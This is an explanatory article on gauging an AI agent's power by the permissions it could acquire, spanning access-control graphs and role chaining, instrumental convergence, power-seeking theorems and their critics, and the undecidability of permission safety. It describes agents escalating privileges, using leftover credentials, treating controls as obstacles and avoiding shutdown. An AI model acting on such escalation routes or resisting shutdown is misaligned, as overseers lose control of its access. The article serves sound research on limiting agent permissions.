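# Measuring an AI agent's power by the permissions it could acquire

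## How can one permission lead to others?

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what in a computer system. An organisation usually keeps a long list of rules, each of which permits a person or program to perform an operation, such as reading a file or deleting a database. A few of these permissions let their holders gain others. An employee who may reset a colleague's password can sign in as that colleague, and a program that may edit the list of rules can give itself new permissions. The list therefore understates what these people and programs could become able to do. Computer scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it matters again now because organisations are giving permissions to AI agents, which choose their own next steps.

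### The basic terms

A *principal* is anything that can hold permissions and act, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A *permission* is a rule that allows a principal to perform one operation on one resource, so reading a file and writing to it require separate permissions.

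A *credential* is a key, password or token that lets its holder act with a principal's permissions. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that any person or program that obtains certain common kinds of key or token can use them, and that organisations often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs. Permission to read such a file can therefore let an agent act with somebody else's permissions.

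Large organisations rarely grant permissions one at a time. Administrators write *policies*, documents that set out which operations a principal may perform on which resources. *How IAM works*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the AWS identity and access management (IAM) system. The system checks each request against every policy that applies, and refuses it unless at least one policy allows it and none explicitly denies it.

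A *role* is an identity that carries permissions but belongs to no one in particular. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a principal that takes on a role receives temporary credentials for it. To take on a role in another account, a user needs both a trust policy attached to the role, which names the principals that may use it, and a policy on the user's side that permits the switch.

An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions, using tools and credentials, to complete a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. In access control, an agent is another principal, except that nobody wrote out its sequence of steps beforehand.

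### Holding, acquiring and causing

An administrator can look up the permissions a principal holds now. The principal could often acquire more, because some permissions let their holder obtain others. It can also cause effects through other principals without gaining any permission.

A large part of the computer scientist Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), builds on the idea that a program can cause effects through other programs. Miller used *permission* for the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly, and *authority* for the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In his example, Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob asks her to, Bob has authority to write to the file, although he is not on the file's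 list of authorised users.

Alan Karp gave a shorter example in a mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) started under the title *Permity*. Suppose a user has permission to call a service that updates a database in response. The user then has authority to make the update, but no permission on the database itself. Karp added that authority depends on how the service behaves, so it can change even when no permission does. He also described a web server that keeps its home page in a file only the server and the administrator have permission to read. Every visitor to the site sees the file's contents, because the server sends them on request, but someone who checked only the permissions might think the file was a good place for secrets.

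In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder's 1979 work on how information moves through a protection system. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions for it in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

Miller's thesis arranges the quantities by inclusion:

current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority

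A principal's eventual permissions are those it will actually come to hold, and its eventual authority covers the effects it will be able to cause. Checking current permissions is trivial, but Miller called the other two intractable because they depend on what every program along the way will do. Analysts therefore settle for a bound. They start from the current permissions and work out which further steps the rules would allow, which gives an answer of either "no" or "maybe".

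A principal's *acquirable permissions* are a bound of this kind. They include everything it holds now or could come to hold or use through a chain of allowed steps, whether or not anyone takes those steps. This bound is too cautious because it ignores behaviour and so treats every program as hostile. Miller complained that this leaves out programs whose whole purpose is to restrain others, such as a go-between that passes requests along until its owner withdraws the access. An analyst who relies on this bound will reject many safe arrangements.

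### A graph of four principals

Chains of permissions are easier to follow in a diagram called a *permission graph*. Each point is a principal, and an arrow from one principal to another means that the first can act as the second or gain its permissions. *Reachability* is whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another.

Suppose an agent, A, holds 2 permissions and may act as B. B holds 4 permissions and may act as C, which holds 3. A fourth principal, D, holds 10, but none of the others may act as D. No two principals share a permission, and the counts exclude the rights to act as another principal. A can act as B directly and as C through B, so it holds 2 permissions but can use 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

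| Principal | Holds | Can use | Can use if B loses the right to act as C | Can use if C gains the right to act as D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can miss that A can reach C. Under A, the reviewer finds two ordinary permissions and a right to act as B. Under B, there are four more and a right to act as C. Each entry seems reasonable, and none connects A with C, so the reviewer finds nothing to object to. On AWS, even a single right to act as another identity can be hard to spot, because the two documents behind it may sit in accounts that belong to different organisations. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) raises the same problem for agents, whose permissions can each look harmless but be risky in combination.

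The last column of the table shows the effect of giving C the right to act as D. This single new rule raises A's total from 9 to 19 and B's from 7 to 17, although nobody has edited anything under A or B. If C had received one ordinary permission instead, each of those totals would have risen by one.

A rule's effect depends as much on the rest of the graph as on the rule itself. Adding an arrow straight from A to C wouldn't change A's total, since A can already reach C through B. But if someone later removed the arrow from B to C to limit A, the direct arrow would still leave A with all 9.

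Chains like this are a normal part of cloud computing. In what AWS calls *role chaining*, a user takes on one role, then uses that role's temporary credentials to take on a second. AWS limits each chained session to one hour. A user also gives up their own permissions while using a role, so under AWS's rules A could use its 9 permissions in turn but never all at once. A might not be able to perform an operation that requires one of its own permissions and one of C's at the same time.

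Arrows of this sort also don't capture authority in Miller's sense. Suppose D runs a service and A is allowed to send it requests. A still cannot act as D, so its total stays at 9, but it can cause some of the effects of D's ten permissions, limited to those that D's program produces on request.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft study, examined how an intruder on one machine could spread to others in an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Its arrows represent control in a broad sense. A machine can act as any account logged in to it, an account can do whatever its groups can do, and accounts and groups control the machines they administer. In the paper's small example, a path runs from Alice's desktop computer to her account, then to a project group, and then to the project's test machine. Removing Alice from the group stops an intruder on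 her desktop from reaching the test machine.

In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, an intruder on almost any machine could have compromised many others. They argued that large organisations had no tools for noticing when individually sensible grants added up to an unacceptable risk. Their system, Heat-ray, analysed the whole graph and proposed removing a few arrows, and administrators could accept or reject the proposals. With the changes it identified, an intruder could spread to a large part of the organisation from 96% fewer machines. Heat-ray also did much better than rules of thumb that judged each change by its immediate surroundings in the graph, which is fairly direct evidence against reviewing permissions one at a time. However, the figures come from one organisation, and some of the arrows represented logins observed over a short period, not permissions an administrator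 had granted.

John Lambert brought the idea to practitioners in 2015 with Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. He wrote that defenders keep inventories of their machines and accounts, while intruders search the connections between them. Among other remedies, he suggested looking for unwanted connections that suddenly open up large parts of a network, as the arrow from C to D does.

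### Least privilege and what it leaves open

The standard advice on how much to grant comes from the 1975 tutorial, in which Saltzer and Schroeder said that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their two main reasons were that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

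Miller and Shapiro illustrated the principle with a game of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save its state to a file. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of the player's permissions, so it could have searched the player's email without breaking any rules.

Solitaire is an easy case because the grant itself is excessive. The four principals are a harder case. Suppose A's task requires one of B's permissions, and B's work requires C. Each grant is necessary when considered alone, yet A ends up able to use 9 permissions for a job that may need 3. The principle's wording leaves unclear whether the "set of privileges" includes what a principal can reach through others. Miller also found it unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and thought the difference enormous.

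Saltzer and Schroeder did consider such chains elsewhere in the same tutorial. To find out whether a user named O'Hara has any way of getting at a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. They discussed this regress as a complication of letting permissions change over time, but did not include it in the principle.

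AI agents make least privilege harder to apply, even before chains of permissions are considered, because the principle presupposes that somebody knows what the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* says that organisations rarely achieve it in practice, and general-purpose agents make it harder because they take on varied tasks and choose their tools as they go. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence). A permission graph can also omit routes, since an agent with strictly limited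 permissions may still, according to NIST, find a credential that someone has left behind and use it to obtain more.

If a list of an agent's permissions understates what it could do, one remedy is to also count the permissions it could acquire. This count might also bear on instrumental convergence, an older worry in AI alignment that agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain power. But the count is useful only if people can compute it, the graph behind it is accurate, and a higher number means a more powerful agent. Could such a count help people oversee an AI agent better than a list of the permissions it already has?

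## Why would the ability to gain permissions count as power?

An escalation path is a chain of allowed steps that leaves a principal with more permissions than it started with. Computer security specialists usually treat such a path as a mistake in the rules. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, asked instead what an agent would have reason to obtain whatever its task. Some of them defined power precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Under their definition, an agent's power depends on everything it could go on to do, not only on what it can do now.

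### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. His talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it will act to prevent shutdown. It will also try to get resources, because they would help it with chess as they would with almost any other goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

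Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis, which he called *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. Some conditions, such as staying in operation or having ample resources, would raise the chance of success for a very wide range of final goals.
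3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise that this is true of its own goal.
4. The agent is therefore likely to pursue those conditions, although nobody gave it that aim.

Bostrom lists five such conditions: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume an agent's goal is benign just because the agent is intelligent.

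The argument also applies to agents with modest goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then go on gathering resources to keep checking the count, provided that doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, yet most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims. An agent could similarly ask for access to a database because it would be useful, without any inner urge to acquire it.

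The move from the second step to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument, because something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. Bostrom's notes give this as one of several reasons why even a superintelligent agent might not develop a technology.

### Permissions compared with resources and self-modification

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom listed permissions separately, but Omohundro came close. He considered designers who put operating-system barriers around a system's code to stop it from rewriting itself. Omohundro argued that if rewriting the code would serve the system's goals, the system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve". It might, for instance, build a second agent to do the computations it cannot do itself, which in access-control terms would give it the authority without the permission.

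An agent can change which actions are available to it later by acquiring resources, modifying itself or acquiring permissions. Money buys computing time, a better planning method lets the agent find plans it would have missed, and a new permission makes the computer system carry out requests it used to reject.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built this idea into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model divides a universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the share it assigns to a region determines what it can do there. If Aᵢ is the set of all actions that could ever be possible in region i, an agent that assigns resources R to that region must choose from a subset, Aᵢ(R). Actions can use up resources or bring in new ones.

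Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main result concerns a region the agent doesn't care about. If the agent can extract resources from that region at no lasting cost and use them to achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. They admitted that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

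In this model, a "resource" can be a technology, or whatever an agent must obtain before its actions have any effect in a distant region. A credential would fit the second description well, since requests to a protected database achieve nothing until the agent has one. However, permissions are not among the paper's examples, and they fit the model imperfectly in two respects.

The agent must divide its resources among regions, so whatever it assigns to one is unavailable to the others during that step. Resources can also run out for everyone else, as when an agent takes the last free processors. Permissions do not run out in this way. Many principals can hold the same one, so an agent that gains read access to a file takes nothing from the file's other readers.

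Second, any resources the agent leaves unassigned carry over automatically to the next step, and nobody can confiscate them. A permission, by contrast, lasts only as long as an institution's computers accept it. Administrators grant permissions, can log their use and can withdraw them. Some permissions also expire on their own, as chained AWS sessions do.

Self-modification is different again because it changes the agent itself. Omohundro thought an agent would modify itself very carefully, since a small mistake that altered its goals would ruin its whole future as judged by its present goals. A new permission only adds to the actions the agent can take and leaves its goals and reasoning unchanged, so the agent would not have this reason to be wary of it.

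A few permissions remove these differences between permissions and other resources. An agent that may edit its own standing instructions, or retrain the model it runs on, can modify itself. If it may delete logs or change who can revoke its access, the institution loses the means of control that set permissions apart. Saltzer and Schroeder's regress, in which one must ask who can change the list of people who can change access, ends in permissions of this kind. A count that weights them the same as permission to read a calendar will leave out most of their importance.

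### A formal definition of power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They used *Markov decision processes*, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number.

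They wrote their measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.
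- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it followed the best possible policy for R.
- E is the average over many reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, adjusts the scale. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction turns this back into 1. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per future step for an agent that acts optimally and whose goal the analyst does not know.

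In a simple case, the agent can move from s in one step to any of k end states, where it stays forever. The end states' rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward, so POWER equals the average of the largest of k random numbers. The chance that all k numbers fall below some value x is xᵏ, so the average maximum is k/(k + 1).

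| End states within reach | POWER, if rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | POWER, if each reward is 1 with a 1% chance and otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.174 |

In the middle column, each extra option adds less than the one before, and POWER can never exceed 1, whereas a plain count of reachable states keeps growing. If each usable permission opened one end state, the single new rule that took agent A from 9 usable permissions to 19 would more than double the count but raise POWER only from 0.90 to 0.95. An agent with nine options can usually find one that suits its goal fairly well, so ten more help only a little.

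In the last column, by contrast, almost every option is useless for any particular goal, so an agent needs many of them to have much hope of finding one that works. POWER there roughly doubles between 9 and 19 options, much as the count does. A count of permissions is therefore a poor guide to POWER where most permissions would serve most purposes tolerably, but a much better one where each purpose needs some particular permission. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that POWER depends on the choice of distribution. They also noted that even an agent stuck permanently in a shutdown state scores 0.5 under the even spread, because some goals happen to reward that state, so the numbers are useful for comparing states but mean little by themselves.

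Counts also don't measure whether an agent can make its choices independently. In simple worlds without chance, an older measure called *empowerment* equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues constructed two situations with the same number of reachable states, but the agent could choose an early reward and a later reward independently in only one of them. Empowerment is the same in both, while POWER is higher where the choices are independent. Counting permissions has the same problem with cloud roles, since nine permissions that an agent can use only in turn give it less control than nine it can use together.

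The paper shows that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in a single step and without fail, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the gap is no more than 0.01. A patient agent that can take on or drop a role at any time therefore has nearly the same POWER before taking the role as after. It gained that POWER when it became able to take the role. This is a good argument for counting the permissions an agent could acquire as well as those it holds, though the argument is weaker if an administrator might remove the agent's access to the role before it takes it.

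The definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy, which can produce odd results. Some sequence of actions would lead almost anyone to buy a winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offered a second version, which uses the best policy the agent actually knows. In their example, an environment has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If each end state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment scores 0.5, one that knows how to reach the three easy end states scores 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 0.83. A list of acquirable permissions is like the 0.83 score because it includes every permission the agent could reach, however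 unlikely the agent is to find the way.

### Penalties for changing what an agent could do

Two earlier proposals use similar quantities to restrain agents. Both subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions change what it could do later.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. For every possible state, they compared how easily the agent could reach it from the current state and from a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so it carries a large penalty. Moving the vase to another table carries a very small penalty, because the agent can move it back.

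In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli gave an agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action and if it did nothing. The agent's penalty grows with the size of the differences, whether they are gains or losses. In small grid-like test environments, the method reduced side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random.

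The two penalties treat new permissions differently. Suppose an agent can reach three end states and receives a one-time offer of a role that would add six more. Relative reachability does not penalize accepting, because its standard form counts only lost options and the agent has lost none. Attainable utility preservation does penalize accepting, because the role raises the average value the agent could attain from 0.75 to 0.90 per step, if the auxiliary goals follow the same even spread as before. Attainable utility preservation therefore better fits a concern about agents that accumulate access.

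However, the method does much less to discourage an agent from following routes that somebody else has left open than from opening new ones. If the offer stays open indefinitely, an agent that does nothing for one step can still reach all nine end states, so the penalty for accepting almost vanishes when the agent is patient.

### What the theorem proves

To study whether agents would seek power, which a definition of power does not show, Turner and colleagues examined which actions are optimal for most goals.

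Their reasoning applies, for example, to a very patient agent that must choose between shutting down, which is one permanent state, and staying on, which lets it choose among nine others. Suppose a reward function gives these ten states ten different rewards. Across all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one-tenth of cases, and the agent does best by staying on in the other nine-tenths. This holds for any ten different rewards, so nobody has to know the agent's goal in advance.

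The paper's main theorem generalises the example from single end states to long-run patterns of behaviour, such as staying in one state or cycling among several. If swapping certain pairs of states would turn one set of patterns open to the agent into part of a larger set, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Here "tend to" means that, for every probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

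The theorem's conditions are demanding. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent follows an optimal policy and cares only about its average reward in the very long run (γ = 1). The patterns in the two sets must also share no states with worthwhile patterns outside those sets. The theorem implies that such an agent tends not to end up in any particular permanent state, and shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid being eaten right away.

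Even under these conditions, the best action is not always the one that leads to more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3, because the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals. Similarly, gaining more permissions can be a detour for an agent whose task needs only the permissions it already has.

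When applied to permissions, the theorem is most useful where a choice permanently closes off alternatives. Accepting a role seldom does this, since the agent can often accept it later or give it up after accepting. Losing access permanently is a better fit. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect an optimal agent to resist losing its routes than to collect every permission within reach. Turner and colleagues also wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

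### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examined whether such theorems support the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He raised five objections and applied them to the work of Turner and colleagues and to that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

He argued first that the theorems establish the wrong premise, because wanting to keep options open is much weaker than wanting control over humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it. This seems right, and Turner and colleagues offered the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources at others' expense only as a conjecture. But for someone deciding how much access to give an agent, it is enough that extra access would help with many goals, including mistaken ones, even if the agent would never seek control over humanity.

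Two further objections concern where an agent's goals come from. Human designers choose rewards with some care, so it is unclear why every way of shuffling those rewards should get equal weight. The theorems also don't allow for agents with moral understanding. Thorstad imagined an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these four actions would rank something other than helping first, but this gives no reason to expect a reasonably decent agent to harm her.

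Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that they may find it hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. A reward for finishing a programming task, for instance, need not depend on how many credentials the agent acquires. POWER can also be defended without predicting behaviour, just as banks limit how much a cashier can withdraw without assuming that the cashier is a thief. It averages over goals because the analyst does not know the agent's real one, which is still a sensible way to measure ability even if it predicts behaviour poorly.

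Thorstad's next objection, which he called the "wise fool problem", is that arguments about AI takeover assume agents clever enough to overcome human opposition, while the theorems model them with simple reinforcement learning, in which rewards attach directly to states and a single state often represents shutdown. A defender can answer that the theorems are about which policy scores best, which doesn't depend on how an agent finds it. But this answer works only for agents that maximise something like a reward over states. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured in a later paper that the results would carry over to advanced trained agents, and Thorstad was right that this goes well beyond what they had proved.

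The most damaging objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep. It can move freely within the network but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem's logic most goals favour going in. Thorstad saw two possible responses. Perhaps agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. Or perhaps agents would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so alike. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the arguments about Dreamland and shutdown both fail.

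The second response is more plausible, and it is compatible with the definition of POWER. If every goal under consideration gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward, the whole network amounts to one option, and its POWER under the even spread is 0.5 regardless of its size. But this means we can't learn about agents merely by counting states and treating all shuffles alike. Turner and colleagues had noted in passing that some shuffles might be likelier than others. Somebody has to judge which differences between states matter. Permission counts have the same problem, since an administrator who replaces one broad rule with ten narrow ones adds nine to the count without enabling anything new.

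### Gallow's objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow criticized the earlier, informal argument. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and used decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

Gallow first argues that Bostrom ran two claims together. Power may be useful to Sia, but it doesn't follow that it would be rational for her to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

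He then proved that if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, her random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one would bring her great wealth. Some biases appear when she has more than two actions, and others when she makes a series of choices. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many situations, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

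The last of these matters most for permissions. Gallow illustrated it with a game in which Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she values them at random, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will very probably wait. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown example, which is some evidence that the preference for open options does not depend on the details of either model.

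But Gallow denied that this bias amounts to a preference for power in the ordinary sense. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias pushes her towards roulette because it leads to more possible choices, even though it may kill her. He also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

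Carlsmith, who has argued that AI may seek power, probably gives the best answer, although he does not direct it at Gallow. He agrees that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, are often too vague. He instead compares an agent's best plan that involves seizing power with its best plan that does not. The comparison depends on the chance of success, the consequences of failure, what the agent would have to do along the way, and how well the alternative would satisfy it. If an agent could take power very easily and by many routes, even a slight benefit might be enough to make it do so. The argument that an agent would seize power needs far more detail when power is hard to get.

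This suggests that Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing matters less for permissions than for billions of dollars. If the rules already let an agent take on a role with one request, pursuing that role may have almost no drawbacks. Gallow anticipated this sort of argument and replied that the drawbacks depend on what an agent wants, so nobody can assume that they are small for Sia. That reply is fair for an agent with completely random desires, but for an agent with a job to do, the main drawbacks are lost time and the risk of failure, and people can often estimate both. Sometimes these drawbacks will outweigh the benefits of seeking power. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

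Carlsmith also distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an agent wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. He observes that societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Limiting an agent's permissions is a form of option control.

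## Can one always work out which permissions a principal could gain?

Anyone who wants to restrain an agent by limiting its permissions needs to know which further permissions it could acquire. In the 1970s, computer scientists proved that no single method can work this out for every principal in every permission system. But the proof depends on systems whose rules can produce very complicated behaviour. For several simpler kinds of system, researchers have found methods that are exact and fast.

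### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a permission system as a table called an *access matrix*. Each row is a principal, and each column is something a principal might act on, such as a file or another principal. The cells contain *rights*, such as "read" or "own", and each right in a cell is one permission.

The table changes only through *commands*. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed list of operations, of which there are six kinds:

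- add a right to a cell
- delete a right from a cell
- create a principal
- create an object, such as a file
- destroy a principal
- destroy an object

The paper's main example has two programs, Sam and Joe. Either may create a file, which makes it the file's owner. An owner can then let another program read the file with a command like this one:

```
LET_READ(giver, receiver, file)
    if the giver's cell for the file contains "own"
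    then add "read" to the receiver's cell for the file
```

Suppose Sam has created two files, Code and Data, and has allowed Joe to run Code. Sam now uses the command to let Joe read Data, which changes one cell.

| | Code | Data, before | Data, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own | own |
| Joe | execute | (empty) | read |

Joe cannot pass the new right on, because the command tests for ownership. If it tested for "read" instead, Joe could let anyone read Data, and so could everyone who received the right from Joe. The table would look the same in both cases, so an analyst has to study the commands as well as the table.

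The *safety problem* is to determine whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could add a given right to a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues called such an addition a *leak*. They stressed that leaks are not necessarily bad, since people need to share things. To exclude harmless sharing, they suggested that the analyst first delete from the table any trusted principals, such as an owner who could give a right away but won't.

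Li and Tripunitara pointed out in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that deleting trusted principals from the table may hide a way to gain a permission, because a trusted principal that never starts a command can still be a go-between in commands that others start. They therefore left trusted principals in the table and excluded only the commands that those principals would start themselves.

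### Why no method works for every system

The proof that the safety problem has no general solution uses the *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine which symbol the head writes, which state the machine enters next and whether the head moves left or right. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

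Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a principal. Each principal owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. A principal's rights over itself record the symbol on its square. The principal at the head's position also has a right that represents the machine's state.
3. Each possible move becomes a command. It tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them and adds the new ones.
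4. If the head moves beyond the last square used so far, the command creates another principal.

For example, suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q with its head on the second square. Its instructions are to write Y, enter state p and move left. The matching command deletes q and X from the second principal's rights over itself and adds Y. It then adds p to the first principal's rights over itself.

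The right that represents the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that solved every safety problem would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. The safety problem is thus *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases.

One can still answer the question for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compared this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. Sam and Joe's system is easy to analyse because its commands make a program the owner of a file only when that program creates the file, so Joe can never become the owner of Data.

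However, the safety question is also unsolvable for some individual systems. A *universal* Turing machine can run any other machine's program from its tape. If a permission system with a fixed set of commands imitates a universal machine, no algorithm can answer the safety question for all of the system's possible starting tables.

Real computers have limited storage, so they can hold only a finite number of principals and files. This makes the question decidable, because an analyst could in principle examine every possible table. But a table with ten principals, ten files and three kinds of right has 600 places where a right may be present or absent, which allows about 10¹⁸⁰ different tables.

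Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command can create anything. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Nobody knows a fast way to solve them, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

### One operation per command

The safety problem is always decidable if each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that, in such a system, the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak has a limited length. With three rights, ten principals and ten files, their formula gives a maximum of 694 commands before the one that causes the leak. An algorithm can therefore try every sequence up to the limit. For any fixed set of commands, a more efficient algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning that the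 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.

If the commands can differ from case to case, the problem is *NP-complete*. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. For example, a command might work only if there are 20 principals who all have rights over one another. Working out whether anyone could ever use it means searching the table for such a group, which is a well-known hard problem.

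A reviewer may find it much easier to confirm that a principal could gain a permission than to confirm that it couldn't. Anyone can prove that a right might leak by listing the commands that would leak it, but Harrison and colleagues thought there was probably no comparable guarantee of a short proof that a system is safe.

The paper acknowledges that limiting each command to one operation is too restrictive for most real systems. Sam could not even create a file and become its owner in a single command, because that takes two operations.

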